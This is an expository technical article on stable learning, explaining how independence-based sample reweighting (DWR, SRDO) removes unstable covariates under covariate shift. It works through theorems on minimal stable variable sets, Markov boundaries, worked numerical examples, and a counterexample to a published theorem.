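# When decorrelating covariates recovers a stable predictor: the theory and its limits

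## What decorrelation by reweighting tries to do

Stable learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with prediction on data that differ from the training data in ways unknown beforehand. Its main technique is to reweight the training samples, using an algorithm that chooses weights to make the input variables statistically independent of one another. A regression on the weighted data should then not rely on inputs that are linked to the outcome only because of where or when the data were collected.

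Covariates (X) are the variables used to predict an outcome (Y). For example, a hospital might predict readmission from age, diagnosis and district of residence. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) starts from cases like this, where hospitals, schools and regions draw on different populations, and correlations among demographic variables in one place may not hold in another.

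### Covariate shift and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X between training and test while the distribution of Y given X stays fixed. For example, a second hospital may have older patients, but a patient of a given age and diagnosis runs the same risk in both. Concept shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X. For example, the second hospital may have better aftercare, so patients with identical records fare differently there. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models what students know, uses the name concept drift and reserves it for cases where the distribution of X does not change. It calls concept drift perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, since the relation of Y to X is what a supervised model estimates. In what follows, concept shift also includes cases where the distribution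 of X changes.

The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift only makes sense where training and test data overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two cover different values of X, because there is no earlier relation to compare with at a value that never occurs in training. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by assuming that the training and test distributions have the same support, meaning that the same values of X can occur in both.

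An analyst who knows the test distribution has a standard remedy for covariate shift, called importance weighting. Each training sample gets a weight ρ(X), the density of X in the test distribution divided by its density in the training distribution. For squared error, *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) gives the identity behind the method:

test error of f = E_train[ ρ(X) · (Y − f(X))² ]

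The weak point is the ratio ρ, because a poor estimate of it adds variance and can make the predictor inaccurate. Stable learning addresses a harder problem, covariate-shift generalization, in which the test distribution is unknown during training, so ρ cannot be estimated. It replaces the test distribution with an artificial one in which all the covariates are independent.

### Why a misspecified regression uses an irrelevant variable

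Covariate shift does little harm to a model that can represent the conditional mean E[Y|X] exactly, because with enough data the fit is right at every value of X, whichever values are most common in the test data. The trouble comes from misspecification, where the model cannot represent E[Y|X] exactly, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) makes this point about linear approximation in general, and *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification by this dependence. With several covariates, according to *Models as Approximations I* (2014), the effect on the coefficients can be virtually impossible to diagnose from summaries of each variable on its own.

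None of this yet explains how a variable with no bearing on the outcome gets into the prediction. Kuang and colleagues divide the covariates into stable variables S, on which the outcome depends, and unstable variables V, which add nothing to the expected outcome for anyone who already knows S. (Xu and colleagues define S more exactly, as the smallest set of covariates that predicts the mean of Y as well as all of them together.) The outcome is then

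Y = Sβ_S + g(S) + Vβ_V + ε, with β_V = 0,

where g(S) is the part of the relation that is not linear and ε is noise independent of the covariates. The analyst fits a linear model and so omits g(S). With centred variables and unlimited data, least squares gives V the coefficient

β_V + E[VᵀV]⁻¹ E[Vᵀg(S)] + E[VᵀV]⁻¹ E[VᵀS] (β_S − β̂_S),

in which β̂_S is the fitted coefficient of S. The true β_V is zero, but the term containing g(S) is not zero if V correlates with the omitted curve. The last term adds a further error if V correlates with S and the regression has got the coefficient of S wrong. V becomes a proxy for the missing curve, which is also the diagnosis in *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (2020). The proxy improves the fit on the training data. In another environment the correlation between V and g(S) may be weaker or may have the opposite sign, while the coefficient stays where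 training left it.

### The three-value example

A case with six possible data points shows the mechanism in full. The three-value example and all its figures are this reference's own calculation.

Let S take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let Y = S², without noise. A second covariate V is 0 or 1, and the probability that V = 1 is 0.8 when S = 0, 0.2 when S = 1 and 0.8 when S = 2. V plays no part in producing Y. Least squares on S and V, with an intercept, nevertheless gives

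predicted Y = −2/3 + 2S + (5/9)V.

The best line in S alone is −1/3 + 2S. Its errors (the true value minus the prediction) are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, so the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. V is usually 1 at the ends and 0 in the middle, so adding a positive amount when V = 1 corrects part of the error. The covariance of V with these errors is 2/15 and the variance of V is 6/25, so their ratio is 5/9.

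On the training distribution, adding V to the regression lowers the mean squared error from 0.222, for the line in S alone, to 0.148. If the probabilities that V = 1 then change to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, this is only covariate shift, because Y is still S² at every point. The regression with V now has a mean squared error of 0.457, about three times its training error, while the line in S alone stays at 0.222. Refitting the regression on the new distribution would give a coefficient of −5/9 for V, the same size as before but with the opposite sign.

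A less drastic shift is enough to make the original regression do worse than the line in S alone. If the three probabilities are q, 1 − q and q, the original regression's error is (136 − 125q)/243, which is lower than the line's only when q is above 0.656. At q = 0.5, where V is a coin toss unrelated to S, the original regression's error is 0.302.

Adding S² as a covariate would remove the problem, because the model would then be correct and V would get a coefficient of zero. But this requires knowing the shape of the curve. Reweighting is for an analyst who knows neither the shape nor which covariate is S and which is V.

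### Weights that make the covariates independent

A weighting function w is a positive function of X whose mean over the training distribution is 1. It turns the training distribution P(X,Y) into a weighted distribution w(X)P(X,Y). Because w depends only on X, every outcome at a given X gets the same weight, and the distribution of Y given X does not change. Reweighting therefore simulates a covariate shift that the analyst chooses.

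Independence weights are a weighting function under which all covariates are mutually independent. One set of them is the ratio between what the joint distribution would be under independence and what it is:

w(S,V) = P(S)P(V) / P(S,V)

In the three-value example, V equals 1 in 60 per cent of the training data. If S and V were independent, the combination S = 1, V = 1 would have a share of 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. Its actual share is 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.067, so its weight is 3.

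| S | V | Y | Share in training | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.75 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.067 | 3 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.267 | 0.75 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 2 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.5 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.067 | 2 | 0.133 |

Before weighting, the mean of Y is 1.89 where V = 1 and 1.33 where V = 0, a gap of exactly 5/9. After weighting, it is 1.67 in both groups. Weighted least squares, which multiplies each squared error by the sample's weight, fits the line −1/3 + 2S, with a coefficient of zero on V.

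The line is still the wrong model for a curve, and its error is 0.222 both before and after the shift. Before the shift, ordinary regression does better, with an error of 0.148. Kuang and colleagues accept this tradeoff and expect their weighted regression to do worse than standard methods when the test data resemble the training data, but better when the distribution has shifted.

### The two-step algorithm

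Xu and colleagues describe the methods of this family as one procedure with two steps:

1. From the covariates, learn a weighting function under which they are mutually independent.
2. Run weighted least squares of Y on all the covariates with those weights.

They use the result to select variables, keeping a covariate if its coefficient is not zero. With finite data hardly any coefficient is exactly zero, so in their experiments they rank the covariates, keep the top five of ten and train a small neural network on those. The linear regression only chooses the inputs, so the final predictor can be as flexible as the analyst likes. In the three-value example, a curve fitted to S alone would have no error in either distribution.

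The methods differ mainly in how they find the weights. Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), from the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues, looks for weights that make the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of covariates small. Full independence of two covariates would require the mean of every product of their powers to equal the product of the means, and zero covariance is only the first of these infinitely many conditions. In the three-value example, S and V are dependent but have zero covariance before any weighting, so the penalty has nothing to correct. Many sets of weights make the covariances small, so DWR also limits the average squared weight, which favours nearly even weights, and holds the mean weight near 1. The original algorithm alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the regression coefficients, each by gradient descent, to reduce the weighted prediction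 error while keeping the covariances under a set limit. The outcome can therefore influence the weights, since lowering the weight of a badly predicted sample also lowers the objective. The two-step version analysed by Xu and colleagues allows only weights that depend on X alone.

*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) introduces SRDO, the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator, which estimates the ratio of the product of the marginal distributions to the joint distribution. This ratio is the formula for the weights in the table above. The algorithm first builds an artificial dataset by randomly sampling each covariate separately from its column in the training data, which preserves each column's distribution but removes the dependence between columns. A classifier then learns to distinguish artificial rows from real ones. If it gives a row probability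 p of being artificial, the row's weight is p/(1 − p), and the analyst can rescale the weights to average 1. In the three-value example, with equally large artificial and real datasets, rows with S = 1 and V = 1 would be three times as common in the artificial data as in the real data. A perfect classifier would therefore give them p = 0.75 and a weight of 3. Unlike DWR, SRDO aims to remove all dependence between covariates, linear or not, but its success depends on the classifier's accuracy.

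### Origins and stated assumptions

The approach grew out of causal inference, where researchers reweight a treated and an untreated group until their other characteristics match. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) extended this balancing from a single treatment to every covariate. It treats each covariate in turn as the treatment and seeks a single set of weights that balances the others in every case. SRDO and DWR followed, both designed for misspecified linear models. Xu and colleagues (2022) gave the general theorems, and Cui and Athey (2022) present stable learning as common ground between causal inference and machine learning. Much of the later work tries to limit the variance that weighting adds. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) uses an iterative procedure, and *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*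 (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages several sets of weights learned from different random starting points.

The three early papers differ on what must stay the same across environments. Kuang and colleagues (2018) treated binary covariates and a binary outcome, and required the whole distribution of Y given S to be the same everywhere, with V adding nothing. The DWR paper assumes this only for the mean of Y given S. Shen and colleagues do not divide the covariates into S and V in their theory. They write the outcome as a linear function of all the covariates, plus noise, plus a misspecification term b(x) whose absolute value is at most δ. The linear part must be stable, but b(x) may change between environments, so their set-up tolerates a small amount of concept shift. They want accurate coefficients and are concerned about collinearity, which means that some covariates are nearly linear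 combinations of others. They prove that the error in the coefficients can be as large as 2δ/γ + δ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the covariates. Strong collinearity brings γ close to zero, so even a small misspecification can cause large errors in the coefficients, however large the sample.

The 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues assumes that there are no unobserved confounders, meaning unmeasured variables that influence both a covariate and the outcome. Their DWR paper assumes that the data contain all the stable variables. The 2018 paper explains that if V correlates with unmeasured influences on Y, then V is a useful predictor in one environment, but its relation to Y may differ in the next. Weights that depend only on X cannot remove this link, because they do not change the distribution of Y given X.

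Reweighting can also balance only the combinations of values that occur in the data. The 2018 paper assumes overlap, which for binary covariates means that each one can take either value whatever the values of the others. Its balancing weights, 1/P(X), give every combination the same total weight. Kuang and colleagues call overlap a strong assumption, since the number of combinations doubles with each added covariate and a real dataset soon lacks some of them. Shen and colleagues need a similar condition to prove that suitable weights exist, namely that the ratio of a uniform density to the density of the data stays between two positive bounds. The DWR paper lists no such assumption, but its solution for the weights divides by an estimate of the joint density and so fails where that density is zero. If V were never 1 when S = 1 in the three-value example, there would be no samples to give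 the weight of 3, and no other weighting could make S and V independent while giving every value of each some weight.

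## The smallest set of variables that predicts as well as all of them

A proof that reweighting succeeds needs a definition of the stable variables that refers only to the training distribution. Xu and colleagues base theirs on the mean of Y. A set T of covariates is a stable variable set if

E[Y|T] = E[Y|X]

in the training distribution. Someone who knows only T then predicts the mean of Y as well as someone who knows every covariate. A minimal stable variable set is a stable variable set with no smaller stable set inside it. The full set X is always stable, so at least one minimal set exists: an analyst who knew the distribution could remove covariates one at a time until any further removal would make the set unstable.

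In the three-value example, {S} is stable because E[Y|S] = S², which is also the mean of Y given both covariates. {S, V} is stable too. {V} and the empty set are not stable, because neither determines S². The minimal stable variable set is therefore {S}.

### Stable in training, optimal at test

Theorem 3.1 of Xu and colleagues connects this definition to the unknown test distribution. It assumes covariate shift, the same support in training and test, and a learner that can represent any conditional mean. According to the theorem, a set of covariates is stable in training exactly when it is optimal at test, meaning that no other set lets the learner predict better on the test data. The minimal stable variable sets are therefore the optimal sets that contain no smaller optimal set.

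For squared error the proof is short. Write m(X) for E[Y|X].

1. Under covariate shift, m is the same function in training and test.
2. Let h(T) be any predictor that uses only the covariates in T. Its test error splits into two parts: E_test[(Y − h(T))²] = E_test[(Y − m(X))²] + E_test[(m(X) − h(T))²]. There is no cross term, because Y − m(X) averages zero at every value of X. No predictor can change the first part. The second part is zero only if h(T) equals m(X) wherever test data can fall. So T is optimal exactly when m(X) depends on X through T alone.
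3. Stability in training is the same condition. If m(X) = h(T), then averaging m(X) over all samples with a given T returns h(T), so E[Y|T] = E[Y|X]. Conversely, if E[Y|T] = E[Y|X], then m(X) is a function of T. The same values of X occur in training and test, so the condition holds in one exactly when it holds in the other.

Applying this result to every smaller set inside T gives the part of the theorem about minimal sets.

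Xu and colleagues list positivity among the assumptions of this theorem. The argument above does not use it, but common support does matter. If the test data contained only cases with S = 0, then Y would always be 0 and the empty set would be optimal at test, although it is unstable in training. If the test data contained values of X that never occur in training, the training data would not determine m at those values.

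### Why there is only one minimal set

Theorem 3.2 shows that, under positivity, a distribution cannot have more than one minimal stable variable set. Theorem 3.1 would be less useful without this result, because the analyst would not know which minimal set to look for. The proof uses a lemma that if two sets are stable, the covariates they share also form a stable set.

To prove the lemma, let C be the covariates that two stable sets share, A those that only one set contains, and B those that only the other contains. Because both sets are stable, there are functions h₁ and h₂ such that

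m(x) = h₁(c, a) = h₂(c, b)

at every value of X that can occur. Fix c, and fix one value b₀ of B. Under positivity, every value of A can occur together with c and b₀, so h₁(c, a) = h₂(c, b₀) for every a. The right-hand side does not contain a. Changing A therefore never changes the mean of Y, which depends on C alone, so C is stable.

The minimal stable variable set is therefore unique. If there were two, their intersection would also be stable. Neither contains a smaller stable set, so the intersection must equal each of them, and the two sets are the same.

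Xu and colleagues also show that the stable sets are exactly those that contain the minimal one. Adding covariates to a stable set never makes it unstable, since the mean of Y depends only on the original members. If five of ten covariates are in the minimal set, 32 of the 1,024 possible subsets are stable.

Positivity also allows membership in the minimal set to be determined one covariate at a time. A covariate belongs to the set exactly when the remaining covariates together are not stable, that is, when m(X) changes with that covariate while the others stay fixed.

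### Exact copies and other gaps in the data

The lemma can fail when V is an exact copy of S, for example because two departments record the same measurement. If we change the three-value example so that V = S in every sample, then E[Y|S] = S² and E[Y|V] = V², which are equal. Both {S} and {V} are stable, and both are minimal because the empty set is unstable, but they have no covariate in common. The proof fails at the step that fixes V and lets S vary, because when V = 0, S must also be 0.

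The test for a single covariate also fails. Dropping either S or V alone leaves a stable set, so an analyst who applied the test to each separately would discard both.

The ambiguity does no harm under the assumptions of Theorem 3.1, because training and test data have the same support. V must therefore still equal S at test time, and either one predicts equally well. But if the copying stops, perhaps because one department changes its instrument, the test data will contain combinations of S and V that never occurred in training, and the theorem will not apply. If S produces Y and V is only a duplicate, the choice between them then matters a great deal, but the training data give no basis for making it.

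Uniqueness can also fail when neither covariate is an exact copy of the other. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example with two continuous covariates, A and B. A is uniform on the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and B is A plus noise of at most 0.3 in either direction. The mean of the outcome is 10 when B is above 0.5 and 0 when B is below −0.5. Neither covariate determines the other, but they always have the same sign, so either one alone gives the mean exactly, and both {A} and {B} are minimal.

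Positivity is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. For discrete variables, Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, describes a weaker condition. It uses a network with a point for every value of A and every value of B, and a line between a value of A and a value of B if they can occur together. If this network is connected, then the intersection property, the lemma's counterpart for conditional independence, holds. The same reasoning works for means. Each line links a value of A to a value of B with the same mean outcome, so the mean is the same throughout a connected network. With shared covariates C, the network must be connected for each value of C.

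The three-value example satisfies this condition even if V is never 1 when S = 1. V = 0 has lines to all three values of S, and V = 1 has lines to S = 0 and S = 2. {S} is therefore still the only minimal set. No independence weights exist in this case, because reweighting requires more combinations of S and V to occur in the data than uniqueness does.

Researchers disagree about how often real data violate these conditions. Xu and colleagues defend positivity by arguing that data always contain some uncertainty. Strobl and Visweswaran (2015), in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models*, also consider it a mild assumption, but acknowledge that other researchers have challenged it with results from gene data. They find those results inconclusive because samples that are too small can produce the same pattern. Boege points out that exact functional dependence, where some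 variables determine others, is common in relational databases and can arise in physical measurements from the laws of nature. Positivity is an assumption to check in tables of administrative records, where one field often follows from another.

### Comparison with the Markov boundary

The minimal stable variable set resembles the Markov boundary, an older concept in statistics and causal inference. A Markov blanket of Y is a set of covariates such that Y is independent of all the others conditional on that set. A Markov boundary is a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it. Positivity makes the boundary unique too.

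A Markov blanket preserves the whole distribution of Y given X, while a stable variable set only has to preserve the mean of that distribution. Equal distributions have equal means, so every Markov blanket is a stable variable set, and the minimal stable variable set lies inside the Markov boundary. The wording of Theorem A.2 in Xu and colleagues reverses the first inclusion, making every stable set a Markov blanket, but the formula printed with the theorem is correct.

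Their Example A.1, which comes from Strobl and Visweswaran, shows that the two sets can differ. Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal covariates and let

Y = f(X₁) + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance g(X₂)².

The mean of Y depends only on X₁, so {X₁} is the minimal stable variable set. The spread of Y depends on X₂, so the Markov boundary is {X₁, X₂}. X₂ is therefore needed for a prediction interval, but not for a point prediction that minimizes squared error. Xu and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 3.1 for tasks that require the full distribution of Y given X. For these tasks, the optimal variable sets at test time are exactly the Markov blankets in training.

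The prediction error can change even with a stable set. Suppose g(X₂) = X₂, using this reference's own figures. The best predictor, f(X₁), has a mean squared error of 1 in training. If the standard deviation of X₂ doubles at test, the error rises to 4. No other set of covariates would do better, because the increase comes entirely from the noise.

For an outcome Y coded 0 or 1, the minimal stable variable set and the Markov boundary are the same, because the mean of Y is the probability that Y = 1, which fixes its whole distribution. With cross-entropy loss, the Markov boundary therefore contains no unnecessary variables, although Xu and colleagues include binary classification among the tasks in which it contains some.

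This also weakens their second argument for the minimal stable variable set, that it is easier to find than the Markov boundary. They cite a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that conditional independence, the usual basis for finding a Markov boundary, is very hard to test from data. With a binary outcome, however, finding the minimal stable variable set is the same problem as finding the Markov boundary. Any advantage of reweighting in that case must come from its assumptions, including positivity and accurate weights.

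Markov boundaries are not always unique. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (2010) considers cases where several sets of genes predict a trait equally well and none contains a redundant gene, and proves that these sets are exactly the trait's Markov boundaries. It was unknown at the time how common multiple Markov boundaries are among distributions that violate the intersection property.

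### Other loss functions

Theorem 3.1 holds for squared error and binary cross-entropy because E[Y|X] is the best prediction under both. Xu and colleagues note that other losses have different best predictions. For the loss |Y − f(X)|^q, the best prediction is the mean when q = 2 and the median when q = 1, and it approaches the mode as q goes to 0.

A covariate can change the median without changing the mean. In an example made for this reference, Y equals f(X₁) when X₂ = 0. When X₂ = 1, Y is f(X₁) − 1 with probability 2/3 and f(X₁) + 2 with probability 1/3. The mean is f(X₁) in both cases, so {X₁} is the minimal stable variable set. But when X₂ = 1, predicting f(X₁) gives an average absolute error of 1.33, while predicting f(X₁) − 1 gives an error of 1. A model that uses only the minimal stable variable set is therefore not optimal under absolute error.

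Maximizing classification accuracy can require fewer covariates than minimizing cross-entropy. For example, if the probability that Y = 1 given the covariates varies between 0.6 and 0.9, the most accurate classifier always predicts 1 and needs no covariates, even though the probability depends on them. Every stable set allows the highest possible accuracy, but so do some unstable sets. *On reliable discovery of molecular signatures* (2009) adds that the smallest set allowing the highest accuracy is not always unique.

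The definition does not apply directly to three or more classes, because labels such as "cat", "dog" and "horse" have no mean. Xu and colleagues leave this case to future work. One could code each class as a separate 0/1 outcome and require a set to be stable for all of them, but such a set preserves every class probability, so it is a Markov blanket.

### Direct causes and the stable blanket

Xu and colleagues identify the minimal stable variable set with the direct causes of Y in a common type of model:

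Y = f(S) + ε, with ε independent of X.

This requires that the equation describe how Y arises, that f change with every covariate in S, and that positivity hold. If ε is the noise that enters Y when it arises, the independence of ε from X means that no covariate can be an effect of Y, since an effect of Y would carry some of that noise. It also rules out an unmeasured cause of Y that correlates with a covariate. An unmeasured cause that is independent of all the covariates is allowed, because it becomes part of ε.

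The equation is not enough if it only describes a statistical pattern. An example from Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, makes this clear. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect:

Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ = Y + I + noise.

The constant I differs between environments, and X₁ and both noise terms are independent standard normal variables. In an environment where I = 0, the mean of Y given both covariates is (X₁ + X₂)/2. The difference between Y and this mean is independent of X₁ and X₂, so the data fit the model above with both covariates in S. The minimal stable variable set is therefore {X₁, X₂}, although only X₁ is a cause of Y.

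In an environment where I = 4, the formula (X₁ + X₂)/2 is too high by 2 on average. By this reference's calculation, its mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 4.5, while that of X₁ is 1 in both environments. This does not contradict Theorem 3.1, because the change in I alters the distribution of Y given X, which is concept shift.

Pfister and colleagues designed a set called the stable blanket for such changes. They start from a causal graph and a list of possible interventions, which are changes to how particular variables arise. They exclude every variable that Y directly affects and an intervention directly changes, along with everything downstream of it. The stable blanket is the smallest set of remaining covariates that separates Y from the other remaining covariates in the graph. They prove that E[Y|stable blanket] is the same in every environment, and that no other set with this property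 predicts Y with lower squared error. In the example, the stable blanket is {X₁} if changes to I are possible and {X₁, X₂} if they are not.

With no interventions, the stable blanket is the Markov boundary read from the graph. With interventions on every variable except Y, it contains only the direct causes of Y. If no intervention acts directly on an effect of Y, the distribution of Y given X stays fixed. The stable blanket then differs from the minimal stable variable set only in also keeping covariates that affect the spread of Y but not its mean.

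The stable blanket covers a wider class of changes, but finding it requires either the causal graph or data from enough different environments to see which relations change. The minimal stable variable set is defined by a single training distribution, so an analyst with data from only one environment can try to find it.

### Whether the minimal set beats larger stable sets

Xu and colleagues describe the minimal stable variable set as minimal and optimal for covariate-shift generalization, but their theorem implies that every stable set is optimal, including the full set X. With unlimited data and a learner that can represent any conditional mean, removing V does not improve prediction. In the three-value example, a table with one prediction for each of the six combinations of S and V would predict S² without error, before and after the shift. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*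 argues for the minimal set because the relation between S and the other covariates can change arbitrarily, but such a change does not affect a model that has learned E[Y|X] correctly.

The case for dropping V therefore depends on conditions that the theorem excludes, such as misspecification. In the three-value example, the straight line that includes V predicts better before the shift and worse after it, and more data would not change that.

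Limited data give a separate reason to prefer the smaller set of variables, even with a flexible learner. Suppose Y is S² plus noise with variance σ², and an analyst predicts Y from a table of cell averages estimated on n training samples. Each average has an estimation error of about σ² divided by the number of samples in its cell. By this reference's calculation, a table based on S alone adds about 3σ²/n to the prediction error, both before and after the shift. A table based on S and V adds about 6σ²/n before the shift and 12.75σ²/n after it, because the combinations that are rarest in training become the most common at test. The disadvantage of including V shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

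Xu and colleagues offer a simulation as evidence that the minimal set is best. They ranked the covariates with SRDO and varied how many the small neural network received. Both the average error over the test distributions and its spread were lowest with five covariates, the size of the minimal set. But the network had only two hidden layers of five units each and learned from a finite sample, so the result fits both explanations.

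When it is unclear whether a covariate belongs to the minimal set and the final learner is flexible, keeping the covariate is usually safer. If it turns out to be unnecessary, the set is still stable, and the learner can overcome the disadvantage with more data. Dropping a member of the minimal set leaves a set that is unstable under positivity, and neither more data nor a more flexible learner can restore the missing information.

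## Proof that independence removes the unstable variables, and how much independence is needed

The two-step algorithm looks for the minimal stable variable set by running a regression on weighted data. Xu and colleagues state two theorems about the regression's coefficients, assuming exact weights and unlimited data. In Theorem 5.1, they claim that every unstable variable gets a coefficient of zero, whichever independence weights the analyst uses. In Theorem 5.2, they claim that for each stable variable, some independence weights give a nonzero coefficient. Theorem 5.1 is correct, but Theorem 5.2 is false as written. A product of two covariates is enough for a counterexample, though a small change to the regression repairs the theorem.

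### Proof of Theorem 5.1

E_w denotes a mean under the weighted distribution, and m(X) denotes E[Y|X]. Xu and colleagues assume positivity and require the weighted means of Y² and of the squared covariates to be finite, so that the covariances below exist. In addition to independence, they require every covariate to have a weighted mean of zero.

Let V be a single covariate outside the minimal stable variable set, and let Z be all the other covariates.

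1. The weights leave the distribution of Y given X unchanged, because w(x) cancels when w(x)P(x, y) is divided by w(x)P(x). Hence E_w[Y|X] = m(X).
2. The minimal stable variable set lies inside Z, so Z is a stable set and m(X) is a function of Z alone. Call it f(Z).
3. By steps 1 and 2, E_w[VY] = E_w[V f(Z)]. V and Z are independent under the weights, so this equals E_w[V] E_w[f(Z)], which is E_w[V] E_w[Y]. The weighted covariance of V and Y is therefore zero.
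4. Under the weights no covariate correlates with any other, so the regression splits into a separate regression for each covariate. The coefficient of V is Cov_w(V, Y) / Var_w(V), which is zero.

The proof holds for f of any shape, because a variable independent of Z has zero covariance with every function of Z, including the part of f that a linear model omits. Yu and colleagues describe the theorem as the foundation of reweighting for independence under covariate shift.

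Making V independent of S as a group is enough to remove it. The regression then splits into one part for S and one for V, and V's coefficient is zero even if the members of S correlate strongly with each other. An analyst who does not know which covariates belong to S has to make all the covariates independent of each other to be safe. Yu and colleagues note that strong correlations within S are common and that removing them greatly increases the sample size these methods need.

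### Zero means or an intercept

Xu and colleagues need the zero means because their regression has no intercept. Without an intercept, the coefficients depend on the means of products such as SV. If S and V are independent but both have non-zero means, the mean of SV is also non-zero, and step 4 fails.

The three-value example shows the size of the effect. Under the independence weights, S has mean 1 and V has mean 0.6. By this reference's calculation, weighted least squares without an intercept gives

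predicted Y = (15/8)S − (5/24)V.

Without an intercept, V has a coefficient of −0.21 even though it is independent of S. The coefficient is exactly zero when an intercept is included, because the regression then depends only on variances and covariances.

In this example S takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and all weights are positive, so no weights can give S a mean of zero. An analyst who wants to omit the intercept must first subtract a constant from each covariate. For SRDO's weights, the right constant is the covariate's training mean, because these weights preserve each covariate's marginal distribution.

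In Proposition 1 of the DWR paper, Kuang and colleagues give an earlier result of the same kind. They state that if the covariates are mutually independent and have mean zero, then V is uncorrelated with both S and the omitted curve g(S). In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues mention independence but neither zero means nor an intercept. The three-value example contradicts Theorem 5.1 as stated there.

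### A product of two covariates breaks Theorem 5.2

Theorem 5.2 is weaker than Theorem 5.1 in two ways. It guarantees only that suitable independence weights exist, so the weights an algorithm finds may not be among them. It also treats the stable variables one at a time, so weights that identify one of them may miss another.

Even this weaker claim can fail. The following counterexample is this reference's own. Let

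Y = X₁X₂,

where both covariates take positive and negative values and positivity holds. The mean of Y changes with X₁ when X₂ is fixed at any value except zero, and it changes with X₂ in the same way. The minimal stable variable set is therefore {X₁, X₂}.

Take any weights that meet the paper's definition. Both covariates then have weighted mean zero, so the coefficient of X₁ is E_w[X₁Y] divided by E_w[X₁²], and

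E_w[X₁Y] = E_w[X₁²X₂] = E_w[X₁²] E_w[X₂] = 0.

By symmetry, X₂ also gets a coefficient of zero. This holds for every weighting the definition allows, so, contrary to Theorem 5.2, no suitable weights exist.

The slope of Y in X₁ at a fixed value of X₂ is X₂ itself. It is positive for some samples and negative for others, and the regression reports only the average, which the zero-mean requirement sets to zero. If we drop the requirement and add an intercept, the best linear fit under independence weights is

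predicted Y = E_w[X₂] · X₁ + E_w[X₁] · X₂ − E_w[X₁] E_w[X₂].

The slope of X₁ now equals the weighted mean of X₂. The regression detects both variables under any independence weights that give both a nonzero mean.

The counterexample depends on the outcome being a product of covariates measured from their weighted means, so that the effect of one covariate reverses as the other crosses its mean. If X₂ is instead a patient's age, with a mean of 50 years, an analyst working without an intercept would first subtract 50 from it. The outcome X₁X₂ would then equal X₁(X₂ − 50) + 50X₁, and X₁ would get a coefficient of 50.

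Theorem 5.2 can also fail with a single covariate. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1, and let Y = X². Then XY = X³, which equals X at all three values, so E_w[XY] = E_w[X] = 0 for every allowed weighting. If X can take more values, E_w[XY] can be non-zero, because a skewed weighting can give X a mean of zero and X³ a non-zero mean.

### Where the published proof goes wrong

The proof of Theorem 5.2, in the paper's appendix C.4, builds the weights in two stages. The first stage sets a distribution for the other covariates, with all of them independent, such that the mean of Y given X_i alone, g(X_i), still depends on X_i. The second sets a distribution for X_i under which X_i and g(X_i) have non-zero covariance. The weight is the product of the two distributions divided by the training density, and the coefficient of X_i is that covariance divided by the variance of X_i.

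The proof includes no check that the chosen distributions have mean zero. For Y = X₁X₂, g(X₁) is X₁ times the chosen mean of X₂, so the first stage succeeds only if that mean is not zero. In that case, the weights in the proof lie outside the set in the theorem. The final formula for the coefficient subtracts the product of the means, which is correct for a regression with an intercept.

With an intercept and without the zero means, the theorem is true. The paper asserts that suitable distributions exist, and a short argument supplies the reason when the covariates take finitely many values. If X_i belongs to the minimal set, then under positivity there are two values of X_i, a and b, and one combination c of the other covariates such that m(a, c) and m(b, c) differ. Choose independence weights that put almost all the weight on c for the other covariates and split nearly all of the weight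 on X_i between a and b. The slope of X_i is then as close as we like to

[m(b, c) − m(a, c)] / (b − a),

which is not zero.

Together with Theorem 5.1, this shows that the minimal stable variable set contains exactly the covariates that have a non-zero slope under at least one set of independence weights. A non-zero slope under any exact independence weights therefore proves that a covariate is stable, but a slope of zero under one set of weights does not prove that it is unstable, because the slope may be non-zero under another set.

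### How rare the failures are

Xu and colleagues acknowledge in Remark 5.1 that "in very rare cases" the algorithms may miss part of the minimal set, because a covariate depends on Y but is linearly uncorrelated with it under the weights. The remark describes the product example correctly but presents the failure as a property of particular weights, although under the paper's own definition the example fails for all weights. Their conference abstract says that the algorithms can identify the variables in the set under ideal conditions, which the paper defines as perfect weights and infinite samples, but those two conditions are not enough.

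With an intercept and no restriction on the means, failures are, in one sense, very rare. Suppose each covariate takes finitely many values. The covariance of X_i with Y is then a polynomial in the weighted probabilities of those values. For a stable X_i, this polynomial is not identically zero, so it is zero only on a set of probabilities with no volume. If an analyst drew the weighted distribution of each covariate at random, all the stable variables would have non-zero slopes with probability one.

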